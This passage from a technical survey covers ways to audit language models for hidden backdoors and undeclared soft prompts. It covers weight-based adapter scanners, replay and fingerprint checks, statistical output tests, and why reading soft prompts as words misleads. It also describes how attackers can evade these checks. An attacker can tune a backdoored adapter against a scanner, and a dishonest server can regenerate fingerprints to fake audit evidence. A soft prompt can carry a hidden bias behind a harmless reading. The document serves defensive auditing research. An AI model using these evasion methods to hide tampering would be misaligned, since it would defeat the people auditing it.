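Most of these studies report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored adapter receives a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. For example, a scanner might give three backdoored adapters scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three clean ones 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The backdoored adapter scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1. A value near 0 means that the clean adapter scores higher in almost every pair.

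AUROC measures only how well a detector ranks adapters, but a deployer also has to choose a threshold score above which to reject them. That threshold may fail even when the ranking is fairly good. After training on Syntactic, PEFTGuard had an AUROC of 0.828 on RIPPLES, but its accuracy was only 57%, slightly better than random guessing.

### Scanners based on singular values

Later scanners summarise the weight change instead of using every number in it. Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength called a singular value. If an update has singular values 9 and 1, the stronger pattern accounts for 90% of the total, whereas if they are 5 and 5, neither dominates. The idea behind these scanners is that a backdoor teaches the model one narrow rule, from trigger to response, so its update should be more concentrated in a few patterns than an ordinary one.

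Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, a paper first released in February, examine a single layer, the 21st. For each of its four attention matrices, they calculate five statistics:

1. The largest singular value.
2. The overall size of the update.
3. The share of the largest singular value in the total.
4. The entropy of the singular values, which is low when a few of them dominate.
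5. The kurtosis of the update's entries, which is high when a few entries are extreme.

A logistic regression scores each adapter by turning a weighted sum of these 20 numbers into a probability. One detector was trained for each of three small models, with 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters per model. Each detector classified all 100 of its test adapters correctly. The test was fairly easy because the test adapters used the same two triggers as the training adapters.

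The most informative statistic also varies between collections. In this study, the overall size of the update was the weakest of the five statistics, but *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that simple size measures gave perfect separation in a set of adapters for Qwen 2.5 1.5B.

*Z-PEFT* (Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues, August 2026) keeps more detail. It splits each layer's query update, value update and the sum of the two by attention head, then calculates 16 statistics for each piece, including the eight largest singular values. In Llama-2-7B, each set of 16 statistics replaces 524,288 matrix entries. A logistic regression then combines all the statistics. The features for 850 adapters take up 164 megabytes, compared with about 3.3 terabytes for PEFTGuard's inputs. On new adapters from familiar attacks and configurations, Z-PEFT reached an AUROC of 0.9986.

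### Results on unfamiliar attacks

A buyer does not know which attack to expect, so the more important test is on attacks absent from the training data. Each cell in the table shows the AUROC on AG News for Z-PEFT first, then PEFTGuard.

| Trained on | Tested on InsertSent | Tested on RIPPLES | Tested on Syntactic | Tested on StyleBkd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InsertSent | 0.999 / 0.996 | 0.829 / 0.851 | 0.917 / 0.892 | 0.882 / 0.965 |
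| RIPPLES | 0.903 / 0.670 | 0.998 / 1.000 | 0.776 / 0.722 | 0.894 / 0.662 |
| Syntactic | 0.880 / 0.845 | 0.601 / 0.828 | 1.000 / 0.998 | 0.959 / 0.986 |
| StyleBkd | 0.952 / 0.718 | 0.872 / 0.795 | 0.996 / 0.849 | 1.000 / 1.000 |

Both scanners are almost perfect when tested on the attack they were trained on, but on unfamiliar attacks the average falls to 0.872 for Z-PEFT and 0.815 for PEFTGuard. Z-PEFT's worst result is 0.601, when trained on Syntactic and tested on RIPPLES. Pitzalis and colleagues list PEFTGuard at 0.722 for that test, but Sun and colleagues reported 0.828, and 0.722 for training on RIPPLES and testing on Syntactic. Pitzalis and colleagues seem to have swapped the training and test attacks when copying the figures. The averages are the same either way, but PEFTGuard's lead on this test is much larger with the original figures, which the table above uses.

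Pitzalis and colleagues also tested the single-layer method, which averaged 0.479, about the same as guessing. They describe a version with five features in total, so the result may not hold for the current version with 20.

Training a detector on several attacks helps it detect one it was not trained on. After training on three of the four attacks, Z-PEFT scored between 0.910 and 0.989 on the fourth. PEFTGuard scored between 0.802 and 0.884 in the same comparison, but its training was limited to 24 hours. Sun and colleagues had already reached 0.922 to 0.993 on these attacks with a different training method and an average of three classifiers, so it is not clear that Z-PEFT's features generalise better.

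Detection can suffer more from a change of adapter type than from a change of attack. Z-PEFT's AUROC on AdaLoRA adapters was 0.263 when it was trained without them. PEFTGuard, trained only on LoRA, scored 0.000 on AdaLoRA, so it gave every clean adapter a higher backdoor score than every backdoored one. AdaLoRA is closely related to LoRA, and both produce a weight update that the scanners can process. Soft prompts are far less similar, which suggests that extending the scanners to them would be difficult.

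An attacker can also adapt to the scanner. Sun and colleagues simulated an attacker who trains a copy of PEFTGuard and adjusts a backdoored adapter's weights to evade detection. At one setting, every adapter got past the scanner. The backdoor then worked on 46% of triggered inputs, down from almost 100%, while accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed at 97%. They consider this drop a substantial setback for the attacker, but a backdoor that works almost half the time is still a serious threat. Neither of the two singular-value studies tested such an attacker.

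### Why the scanners do not work on soft prompts

All three scanners start from the change in a weight matrix, ΔW = BA. A soft prompt has no A or B, so ΔW is zero in every layer. PEFTGuard's input would be 1.07 billion zeros. The singular values would also be zero, which makes their shares of the total undefined (zero divided by zero). Even if the software replaced the undefined values with a default, it would give harmless and malicious soft prompts the same score. More training data cannot fix this, because the inputs contain no information about the prompt.

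Scanners that monitor a LoRA while it runs have the same problem, because a model with only a soft prompt has no LoRA to monitor. *LoRAScan* (2026) monitors the numbers that a LoRA computes in its first step, when matrix A compresses the vector at each token. Obidov, Guo and colleagues found that a trigger causes a large spike in these numbers at a few tokens. LoRAScan selects the 5% of LoRA attachment points that vary least on clean prompts, and rejects an input if the spikes there are unusually high. In tests on backdoored LoRAs, it rejected 98.49% of triggered inputs.

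*CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) examines the same blind spot in image classification. It studies CLIP, a model that matches images with text, after an outside company has adapted it by prompt tuning. The backdoor is in a small added network that generates prompt vectors for each image. CLIP's encoders stay frozen, so methods that look for damage to them cannot tell a clean model from a backdoored one. CLIP-Inspector instead searches for a faint image pattern that makes the model put unrelated pictures in one class, and flags the model if this is unusually easy for some class. It correctly classified 47 of 50 models as clean or backdoored. The method has to run the model and needs a list of possible classes, which a chatbot that writes free text does not have.

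### Training a classifier on the prompt itself

An auditor who has the soft prompt's file could train a classifier directly on the prompt's matrix. The input would be small, since a 256-vector prompt for GPT-OSS-20B has less than a thousandth as many numbers as PEFTGuard takes in for one adapter.

The closest experiment used images. *Prompt Backdoors in Visual Prompt Learning* (2023) studied visual prompts, which are learned pixels added to a picture to adapt a frozen image model. The researchers made 340 clean and 340 backdoored prompts for CLIP on one image dataset, then trained a small neural network to distinguish the two kinds using only the prompts themselves. It classified every test prompt correctly, even when the triggers were in positions not seen in training, and needed about 60 training prompts for stable results. The researchers still thought the approach impractical for customers,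 because anyone able to train that many prompts would not need to buy one.

That objection is weaker for a marketplace or a large auditor, which could spread the work over many prompts. The result is limited, since all the prompts were for the same model and task, and pixels differ from the vectors in a language model's input. There appears to be no published classifier of this kind for the soft prompts of language models. *SABRE-FL* (2025) screens contributors who train a CLIP prompt together, but its detector examines embeddings of their images, not the prompt. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, May 2026) lists attacks in embedding space among the open problems.

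To build one, an auditor would need at least the following for each base model:

- Several hundred harmless soft prompts, trained on varied tasks with different lengths and starting values.
- A similar number of malicious ones, covering several kinds of backdoor as well as prompts that misbehave without any trigger.
- Whole categories of attack kept out of training, to test the classifier on unfamiliar ones.

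A classifier for soft prompts would need a new set of training examples for each base model, because the same vector can have a different effect in another model. Two LoRAs with different matrices A and B can have the same product BA, and therefore exactly the same effect, so scanners use the product and ignore how training split it. There is no equally simple way to convert soft prompts with the same effect to a common form, so a classifier might learn the quirks of a training recipe, such as the starting values, instead of signs of malice. Even a good classifier would only help an auditor judge the effect of vectors they already have, and could not reveal a soft prompt that an intruder has hidden.

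### Context as a temporary weight change

There is a sense in which a soft prompt does act like a change to the weights. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved that the effect of any context on a token equals the effect of a particular update to the feed-forward network that follows the attention block. In the simplest case, let W be the first weight matrix of that network. Let a be the attention block's output for the token without the soft prompt, and b its output with it. The update is

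ΔW = W (b − a) aᵀ / ‖a‖²

where aᵀ is a written as a row and ‖a‖² is the sum of its squared entries. Multiplying by a gives

(W + ΔW) a = Wa + W(b − a) = Wb

so the changed matrix without the prompt produces exactly what the original matrix produces with it. The update has rank one, meaning that it is a single column multiplied by a single row, like the smallest possible LoRA. Of all the matrices that achieve this match, it is the one with the smallest overall size.

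In the earlier example of an attention head, a prompt vector moved the output from a = (3, 1) to b = (0.5, 3.5). For simplicity, let W be the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged. Here b − a = (−2.5, 2.5) and ‖a‖² = 10, so the update has rows (−0.75, −0.25) and (0.75, 0.25). Adding it to W gives a matrix with rows (0.25, −0.25) and (0.75, 1.25), which turns (3, 1) into (0.5, 3.5).

The proof does not assume that the context is text, so it also applies to soft prompts. Most models add a block's input back to its output, which requires a second correction. In *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025) worked out the corrections for modern designs such as Gemma and Llama. When they removed the prompt from a Gemma 3 model and applied the corrections using 32-bit numbers, the model produced the same tokens as it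 had with the prompt. With the less precise bfloat16 format, 87.5% of the tokens matched, and a more stable version of the calculation raised this to 100%.

There is no file containing the weight update, ΔW, for an auditor to scan. Dherin and colleagues describe the update as part of a computation that is "never performed on the hardware". The server applies the original W to the changed attention output and never calculates ΔW. To calculate it, an auditor would need to know b, and would therefore already have to be running the model with the soft prompt.

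The update also differs for each token. At the position where the same prompt vector received less attention, it moved (3, 1) only to (2, 2), so the update there has rows (−0.3, −0.1) and (0.3, 0.1), less than half as large as before. No single stored matrix could reproduce both positions, because it would have to turn (3, 1) into two different outputs. Goldwaser and colleagues had to recalculate their updates for every token the model generated.

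*Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) derives the fixed matrix that comes closest, on average, to the updates for many tokens. For the two positions in the example, this matrix would turn (3, 1) into (1.25, 2.75), halfway between the two correct outputs. Dherin and colleagues tested such a matrix on a one-layer model trained on simple numerical tasks, and it became more accurate as they fitted it to more examples. An attacker who saved this matrix into the model's weight files would no longer need the soft prompt, but the files would fail the hash check.

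## Replaying requests on a trusted copy of the model

A soft prompt changes what the model computes without changing the weight files. In a replay check, the auditor looks for this change by running a logged request on a trusted copy of the model and comparing the result with the server's. If the server put a soft prompt P in front of the declared text X, it computed on [P; X], while the trusted copy computes on X alone, so the results generally differ. The auditor can find this difference without having the soft prompt's vectors or knowing what they mean.

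### The procedure

1. The auditor takes a request from the log, with the served response, the system prompt, the chat template and the sampling settings.
2. The auditor converts the text into tokens exactly as the server should have done.
3. The trusted copy processes the request and the served response together in one pass. It doesn't write its own answer. At each position of the response, it computes activations and next-token probabilities from the text so far.
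4. The auditor compares these with whatever the server recorded at the same positions.
5. The auditor judges the differences against those that honest servers show.

The third step is much faster than generating the response, because the copy handles all positions in parallel. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which describes a model trained on computers its developers did not control, reports checks up to 100 times faster than generation. The developers can check a random sample of the work, and the owners of the computers do not know which part is checked.

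If the deployer uses an approved soft prompt, the auditor includes it in the replay. A match is then evidence that the server used that soft prompt, though weaker evidence than comparing the files, because two different soft prompts can have nearly the same effect. A mismatch may mean that the server loaded an old version or no soft prompt.

The last step is necessary because results from honest servers also differ slightly. Computers round every sum, so (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c), and the order in which a graphics processor adds numbers depends partly on how busy it is. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a Qwen3 model, always choosing the most probable token, produced 80 different outputs from 1,000 runs of the same input. Special software can remove this variation on fixed hardware, so the auditor can require an exact match. Otherwise,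 the auditor needs a threshold for how much difference to accept.

### Comparing cache entries and activations

An auditor whose logs include the key-value cache can compare it with the cache from the replay. A soft prompt of 256 vectors adds 256 positions to the cache, so a complete copy has more positions than the declared text accounts for. If the log covers only the text positions, the auditor should compare entries from the second layer on, since first-layer entries do not depend on the content of earlier positions.

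Activations are an alternative, but they take up a lot of space. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) calculate in *TOPLOC* that storing only those of the last layer for 100,000 requests of 4,096 tokens to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model would take 6.7 terabytes. Their method keeps a compact fingerprint instead. Once every 32 tokens, the server takes the 128 largest activations of the last layer, because rounding affects these least, and stores the coefficients of a polynomial that maps each activation's index to its value. The fingerprint takes 258 bytes per 32 tokens, compared with 262 kilobytes for the full activations in Llama 3.1 8B.

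To check it, the auditor recomputes the activations, finds the 128 largest and compares each with the polynomial's value at that index. Computers store these numbers as a string of digits and a power of two, much like scientific notation. The replay fails if more than 38 of the 128 powers differ, or if the digits differ too much where the powers match.

Ong and colleagues tested altered prompts as well as altered models. They secretly added three text instructions, one of them only a few words long.

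| What differed between server and replay | Differing powers, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Only the hardware or the attention software | At most 28 |
| Hidden instruction to praise tacos | At least 67 |
| Hidden instruction to avoid homelessness and poverty | At least 74 |
| Hidden instruction to advertise a vitamin supplement | At least 95 |
| A different model | At least 125 |

The threshold of 38 separated every honest run from every altered one. A soft prompt that moves the activations as far as these instructions did should show up in the same way, but the study did not include one. Ong and colleagues expect small changes to a prompt to be much harder to detect.

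Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026) confirmed this weakness in *TensorCommitments* by swapping names or adjectives in prompts. Their method improved detection of prompt tampering by 48% over TOPLOC. The server commits to the activations of many layers with a short cryptographic tag that it can't change afterwards. The auditor then picks some entries and checks that each follows from the approved weights and the committed values of the layer below. This takes 12 milliseconds and no graphics processor, because the auditor does not rerun the model. But a server with a soft prompt still does all its arithmetic correctly, so to catch it the auditor must also confirm that the committed inputs to the first layer are exactly the embedding rows of the declared text.

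Karvonen and colleagues also propose a fingerprint called Activation-DiFR. The server multiplies the activations by a random matrix that the auditor knows, which reduces thousands of numbers to a handful, and the auditor measures how far these are from its own result. Two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit quantisation, a common way to save memory by rounding a model's weights. The method needs 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy. The tests covered altered models and cache formats but not altered prompts.

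### Comparing token probabilities

Some servers return the probabilities of candidate tokens along with the text. An auditor who has the full distribution at each position can calculate the KL divergence between the served and replayed predictions. Many services return probabilities for only the top few tokens, but the auditor can still compare those.

Without a trusted copy, the auditor can compare a service's outputs with its own earlier outputs. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a study that requested the probabilities of a single token from 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months. It found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. This kind of monitoring could reveal the day somebody attached a soft prompt, but it would miss one attached before monitoring began.

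### How a server can fake the evidence

Fingerprints and probabilities come from the server under suspicion. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a dishonest party who controls the server can generate any text, run the approved model over it afterwards, and submit the fingerprints from the second run. To hide a soft prompt P, they would generate the response from [P; X] and then process X and the response without P. This would require one extra pass, and the fingerprints would match the approved model's perfectly. Comparing activations can therefore detect an intruder who doesn't control the logging, or an operator's own mistake, but not someone who uses the server to fabricate evidence for the audit.

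To catch that server, the auditor has to check whether the approved model would have chosen the tokens in the response. Ordinary sampling makes this difficult because the model can give many different answers to the same request. Karvonen and colleagues' method, Token-DiFR, removes most of this variation by having the server and the auditor use the same random seed. Popular serving software picks a token by adding random noise to each token's score and taking the highest total. The seed determines the noise, so the auditor can repeat the choice.

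Suppose the trusted copy scores "approve" at 2.0 and "deny" at 1.5, and the seed adds noise of 0.1 and 0.3. The totals are 2.1 and 1.8, so an honest server writes "approve". A soft prompt that raises the score of "deny" to 2.5 brings its total to 2.8, and the server writes "deny". In the auditor's totals, "approve" is still ahead by 0.3, and this gap is the Token-DiFR score for that position. Rounding can also change which token is chosen, but usually only when the totals are close. The auditor averages the scores over many tokens and caps extreme values.

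In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. The method identified 4-bit quantisation with an AUROC above 0.999 after 300 tokens, but needed thousands of tokens to identify a less precise cache format. The user or auditor should set the seed, because a server that chooses its own could search for one that fits its answer. If every token matches under a seed fixed in advance, any soft prompt did not change the wording of that response.

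Karvonen and colleagues did not include altered prompts in these controlled tests, but they found some in practice. They sent 2,000 requests to each of five companies serving Llama 3.1 8B and set the servers to always pick the most probable token, which makes a shared seed unnecessary. Outputs from two companies, Cerebras and DeepInfra, diverged clearly from the reference. Both were using an older chat template with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference. So the method can respond to undeclared input, although here the cause was harmless and someone had to find it by hand.

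A server could evade detection by detaching its soft prompt whenever a caller asks for the most probable token. Replaying ordinary user traffic prevents this evasion but requires the sampling seeds.

### Measuring surprise from text alone

Often the auditor has only the served text and a trusted copy. Let p_t be the copy's probabilities for the token at position t, given the text so far, and y_t the token that the server returned. Define

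surprisal: s_t = −log p_t(y_t)

entropy: H_t = −Σ p_t(y) · log p_t(y), summed over all tokens y

The entropy H_t is the average surprisal of a token drawn from p_t, so s_t − H_t averages zero under honest serving, whatever the topic of the text. The copy must use the server's temperature, which controls how freely the model picks less likely tokens, and the server's rules for excluding rare tokens.

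Suppose that over 10,000 tokens the difference averages 0.05 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), with a standard deviation of 0.8. The standard error of the mean is 0.8/√10,000 = 0.008, so

z = 0.05 / 0.008 = 6.25

An honest server would produce a mean this far from zero less than once in a billion audits. The calculation holds even though the tokens depend on one another, because each difference has an expected value of zero given everything before it. About 2,300 tokens would give z = 3.

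A soft prompt that affects few requests is much harder to detect. If it causes the same shift on only one request in a hundred, the overall mean falls to 0.0005, and reaching z = 6.25 takes about 100 million tokens. Scoring each request separately, or looking only at the most extreme tokens, can help. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a fault that affected 1% of tokens. On one model, their average score failed to detect it, but a score based on the largest deviations detected it reliably within 10,000 tokens.

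The average can also stay at zero when the distributions differ. Suppose the trusted copy gives "approve" a probability of 50%, and "deny" and "refer" 25% each. The surprisals are 0.693, 1.386 and 1.386, and the entropy is 1.040. A soft prompt makes the server choose "approve" and "deny" half the time each and never "refer". The mean surprisal is still 0.5 × 0.693 + 0.5 × 1.386 = 1.040, which equals the entropy, so the average difference is zero.

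The reason becomes clear when q stands for the server's actual distribution. The expected difference is then

H(q) − H(p) + D(q‖p)

Changing the model adds the divergence D(q‖p) to the mean surprisal, but more predictable output lowers the entropy H(q), so the two effects can cancel. An attacker can make them cancel deliberately. Karvonen and colleagues adjusted the temperature of a quantised model until its mean surprisal matched the reference. Detectors based on the mean then did little better than guessing, but Token-DiFR still worked.

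### Comparing samples of text

Other text-only tests draw many answers and compare their whole distributions. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) collects about ten answers to each of 25 prompts from the service and the same number from a trusted copy, then counts how often two answers have the same token in the same position. If answers from the same source agree more than answers from different sources do, the distributions differ. To check whether the gap could be chance, the test repeats the calculation many times on samples drawn only from the trusted copy.

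The test detected quantised and watermarked models with a median power (detection rate) of 77.4%. In 2024, it flagged 11 of 31 commercial Llama endpoints, at less than a dollar per audit. Gao and colleagues tested altered models and sampling settings, but not altered prompts.

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) did test hidden prompts in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*. Their test needs only one served answer per request, so it can use ordinary traffic:

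1. The auditor collects one answer to each of 100 requests.
2. The trusted copy writes 100 answers to each of the same requests.
3. The copy scores every answer by how far down its own list of likely tokens the chosen words were, using the average logarithm of their ranks.
4. For each request, the auditor finds where the served answer's score falls among the copy's 100 scores, as a fraction from 0 to 1.
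5. If the server is honest, these fractions spread evenly between 0 and 1. A standard statistical test checks whether they do.

Zhu and colleagues gave two models three jailbreak prompts, which are instructions meant to make a model ignore its safety training. They also simulated a server that uses the altered setup for only some requests. The table gives the chance of detection averaged over all possible shares of requests that use the altered setup, from none to all, so even a very good test scores below 1.

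| Hidden change | Rank-based test | Model Equality Testing |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak prompt | 0.858–0.895 | 0.753–0.816 |
| 4-bit quantisation | 0.392–0.642 | 0.214–0.625 |
| 8-bit quantisation | 0.049–0.132 | 0.043–0.158 |

Both tests detected these prompts far better than they detected quantisation. But jailbreak prompts change the tone of nearly every answer, so these results probably overstate how well the tests would detect subtler steering.

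*AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested milder prompts on five small models, keeping the weights fixed and adding a system message. The message was a single space, a short standard sentence, or about 50 tokens of customer-service instructions. Model Equality Testing detected a difference in 10 of the 15 cases and the rank-based test in 8. Model Equality Testing detected even the single space on three models. In comparisons of 36 models with themselves, with no added message, Model Equality Testing gave no false alarms and the rank-based test gave two.

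Wang and colleagues count the alarms as errors because they want to know whether a provider has swapped the model. For an auditor looking for undeclared input, they are correct detections. The tests still missed a third to a half of the cases, and all the hidden prompts were text, not soft prompts. Someone training a soft prompt could make it harder to detect by penalising departures from the plain model's predictions on ordinary requests. A pass should therefore be treated as limited evidence that there is no undeclared input. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an audit of unofficial resellers that uses Model Equality Testing, likewise warns that a pass covers only the samples tested and does not certify that the reseller serves the model faithfully.

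### Noise and unknown settings

The threshold for a mismatch depends on what the auditor accepts as honest variation. Karvonen and colleagues ran an unaltered Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters on different serving software from the reference. Its mean Token-DiFR score was 0.06, slightly higher than the 0.05 for a 4-bit version on the reference software. An auditor who accepts both kinds of software has to set the threshold so high that a fairly weak soft prompt would also pass. It is better to replay on the same hardware, software and number format as the server.

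Undeclared quantisation causes a similar problem, since it changes the output by itself. An auditor who suspects it can replay the requests on several quantised copies and see whether one matches. An unknown temperature or rule for excluding rare tokens also shifts the surprisals. Gao and colleagues found that their test easily detects a changed temperature.

### Closed weights and secret system prompts

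Most of these methods need the model's weights, which the makers of many leading models keep private. A reseller's customer can instead use the maker's own service as the reference. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) proposes this for a test that compares very short answers. That test's threat model includes providers that recognise published audit questions and send only those to the genuine model, so an auditor should keep some questions private. Using the maker's service as the reference can't reveal a soft prompt in that service, because the reference would contain it too.

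*IMMACULATE* (2026) lets makers undergo an audit without disclosing their weights. The maker publishes a hash of the model, and the server commits to the scores behind each token as it answers. If a user requests an audit, cryptographic methods check the computation. Logging takes about a kilobyte per token. As with any replay, the check has to cover the declared input as well as the model, or a soft prompt could go undetected.

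Hidden system prompts are a more common obstacle. Wang and colleagues compared the prompt lengths reported by 75 endpoints with the lengths they expected, and found that 44% of the endpoints deviated from the model's official template, in some cases because of a hidden system prompt. This comparison may miss a soft prompt, because a server can leave the extra positions out of the length it reports.

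An operator that wants to keep its instructions from the public can give them to the auditor in confidence for the replay. If the auditor already has a candidate text, a method called Prompt Detective can test it from the outside. *Don't Change My View* (2025) explains that the method compares the average meaning of the service's answers with that of answers produced under the candidate text. If the operator discloses nothing, a replay cannot distinguish the operator's secret text from a soft prompt.

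### From a mismatch to its cause

A mismatch shows only that something differs from the declared setup. In one audit, Model Equality Testing flagged a Mistral endpoint in every trial. The service was leaving out the space at the start of each answer, and once Zhu and colleagues restored it, the detection rate fell to 21%. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists fine-tuning, quantisation and a new system prompt among the changes a deployed model can undergo. A soft prompt can produce the same kind of alarm as these changes.

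AgentProv, a test by Wang and colleagues, can help narrow down the cause of a mismatch. It gives a model several equivalent tools, such as three calendar programs, and records which one the model picks. These preferences depend mostly on the weights. The test detected every swap among 36 models but reacted to only 1 of the 15 added system messages. If the text differs from the reference but the tool choices match, altered input is a more likely cause than a different model.

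The inference is weak, however. Among nine commercial endpoints, that pattern appeared at four of the five that showed signs of a hidden prompt, but also at two of the four that showed no such signs. A soft prompt trained to change tool choices would not produce that pattern.

The auditor can rule out other causes by changing one thing at a time and replaying the same requests. Correcting the template, the number format or the sampling settings may remove the mismatch. If the mismatch disappears when the operator empties the cache, altered cache entries are the likely cause. If it remains and the weights in memory match the approved ones, the auditor should examine the first layer's input and look for a cache prefix, since either could contain the undeclared vectors.

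## Translating the vectors into words

An auditor who has found a soft prompt, in a supplier's file or in the first layer's input, will want to read it. The simplest way is to replace each vector with the closest word in the model's vocabulary. This takes seconds and always produces words, but the words are a poor guide to what the soft prompt does.

### Nearest-word projection

Let p be one vector of the soft prompt and E_t the row of the embedding matrix for token t. Nearest-word projection translates p as

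word(p) = the token t with the largest p · E_t

where the dot product p · E_t multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. Other versions pick the row at the smallest distance from p, or at the smallest angle to it. The versions can disagree, because the dot product favours long rows. The auditor repeats the look-up for every vector and reads the tokens in order. Unlike the exact-row test, the projection returns a word for any vector, however far it is from every row.

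Take the four-word vocabulary from the exact-row test again, with the vectors a = (0.7, 0.3, −0.4) and b = (0.8, 1.0, −0.6).

| Token | Row | a · row | b · row |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | (0.2, −0.5, 0.1) | −0.05 | −0.40 |
| refund | (0.9, 0.3, −0.4) | 0.88 | 1.26 |
| deny | (−0.6, 0.8, 0.5) | −0.38 | 0.02 |
| approve | (0.4, 0.1, 0.7) | 0.03 | 0.00 |

Both vectors translate as "refund", whether the translation uses distance or angle. The model can still treat them differently. Suppose a unit in the first layer subtracts a vector's second number from its first and switches on only if the result is positive. The result is 0.4 for a and −0.2 for b, so only a switches it on.

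Such collisions are unavoidable. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) proved in *Prompt Waywardness* that infinitely many vectors project to each word, whichever measure of distance the projection uses. In the example, the row nearest to "refund" is "the", 1.17 away. Any vector within half that distance of "refund" is closer to it than to any other row, and there are infinitely many such vectors. The dot product is not a distance, but it has the same problem because doubling or tripling a vector never changes its word.

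### The Prompt Waywardness hypothesis

Collisions would matter little if all the vectors that share a word had similar effects. Khashabi and colleagues proposed that they do not. According to their hypothesis, for every prompt length L, model M and dataset D there is a small number Δ such that, for any text of L tokens, there exists a soft prompt P of L vectors with two properties:

1. |loss(P) − loss(P*)| < Δ on the test data, where P* is the soft prompt with the lowest loss on the training data.
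2. The nearest-word projection of P is exactly the chosen text.

For any text, there could then be a soft prompt that translates into it and performs a task almost as well as the best prompt of the same length, even if the text gives instructions for a contradictory task. Δ may depend on the length, the model and the dataset, but the same Δ has to hold for every text. The hypothesis is only that these misleading prompts exist, so it doesn't imply that ordinary training produces them.

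Khashabi and colleagues tested whether a soft prompt can solve a task while projecting to unrelated text, using GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) and five classification tasks. They collected 62 texts unrelated to these tasks: 32 instructions for other tasks and 30 random sentences from a large collection of training text. For each task and text, they looked for a soft prompt that solved the task and projected to the text. They compared its accuracy with that of an unconstrained soft prompt of the same length and averaged the results over three random seeds.

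| Task | Accuracy, unconstrained | Accuracy, reading as unrelated text | Relative loss | Word overlap with that text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews, 2 classes) | 92.4% | 91.9% | 0.6% | 98.1% |
| SST-5 (film reviews, 5 classes) | 50.3% | 49.3% | 2.0% | 94.2% |
| AGNews (news topics) | 88.1% | 87.3% | 0.8% | 97.4% |
| Subj (fact or opinion) | 90.5% | 89.2% | 1.5% | 95.9% |
| TREC (question types) | 88.0% | 86.0% | 2.3% | 86.1% |

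On four tasks, the overlap was at least 94% and the loss at most 2%. TREC was the exception, perhaps because good prompts for it are hard to learn at all. An overlap of 94% usually means one wrong word, which is slightly short of the exact match in the hypothesis, although some prompts did match exactly.

A wrong word is occasionally a clue. In one prompt for rating film reviews, a sentence that should have ended in "passive sheep" ended in "terrible sheep". In another version it ended in "terrible GoPro", and "GoPro" has nothing to do with film reviews. An auditor could investigate a stray word like "terrible", but a careful supplier would publish a prompt without one.

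Soft prompts constrained to project to the true definition of their task lost 1.6% accuracy on average, while those constrained to project to irrelevant text lost 1.4%. If the projection reflected the task, the true definitions should have caused the smaller loss.

Larger models made the mismatch easier to achieve. On SST-2, the loss fell from 1.2% for the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to 0.2% for the largest, with 1.5 billion. Longer prompts also made it easier. The overlap stayed below 60% with four vectors, but with 14 or more it was close to 100% with little loss. Models in use today are far larger than GPT-2, and the prompts that Zhang and colleagues trained have 256 vectors, so both trends are unfavorable for an auditor.

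### Why the words and the effect come apart

Khashabi and colleagues offer a two-part explanation. First, they prove that each word has a region of vectors around it, so training can change a vector without changing its translation. Second, they suggest that because the soft prompt enters before the first layer, every later layer can amplify a small difference in it. The second part is an intuition that fits the results, and it would explain why bigger models, which are also deeper, show the effect more strongly.

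In image models too, the word nearest to a trained embedding can be unrelated to what the embedding does. *Wayward Concepts in Multimodal Models* (Trabucco, Gurinas and colleagues, 2025) trained 4,800 embeddings for 40 visual concepts in three models, one that generates images, one that finds objects in them and one that classifies them. Each embedding was kept within a set distance of an unrelated word. Performance stopped improving once that distance reached half the gap between that word and its nearest neighbor, and within this range the unrelated word is always still the nearest. For example, one embedding whose nearest word was "cat" made the image generator draw a vase. Starting from a relevant word brought no advantage.

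Cutting the generator's text encoder short also showed where the change happened. With an embedding trained near "strawberry" to mean "sombrero", the generator still produced strawberries when the encoder stopped after its early layers, and the sombrero appeared only near the last of the 24 layers. So the nearest word can correctly describe what the first layers receive but not what the model does with it.

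### The résumé-ranking scenario

Khashabi and colleagues describe how this could harm a customer. In their example, a company sells a soft prompt that ranks résumés by qualifications and merit. The vectors also lower the ranking of applicants from a minority group, whether or not the company intended it. To reassure its customers, the company shows them the projection, which reads as a harmless definition of the task. The customers may test the soft prompt on a few résumés and not notice the bias, because none of the applicants belongs to that group.

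The scenario is hypothetical, and the irrelevant texts in the experiments concealed ordinary classification tasks, not discrimination. But the argument about regions of vectors applies to any task, so a harmless reading should not reassure an auditor about the soft prompt's effect. An alarming reading is also weak evidence of harm, since the words may be unrelated to what the vectors do.

### Nearest words after ordinary training

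Khashabi and colleagues deliberately searched for misleading prompts, but newer work finds that ordinary training also leaves the nearest words uninformative. The most detailed evidence comes from *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* (Zhang and colleagues, November 2026).

Developers often turn one model into separate experts in mathematics, coding or other fields using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. Merging these experts usually means changing the model's weights again. Zhang and colleagues instead leave the original model's weights unchanged and train a soft prompt for each expert on that expert's answers, normally only the correct ones. They combine experts by placing the prompts one after another in the system message.

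They measure success as

R = 100 · (prompted score − original score) / (expert score − original score)

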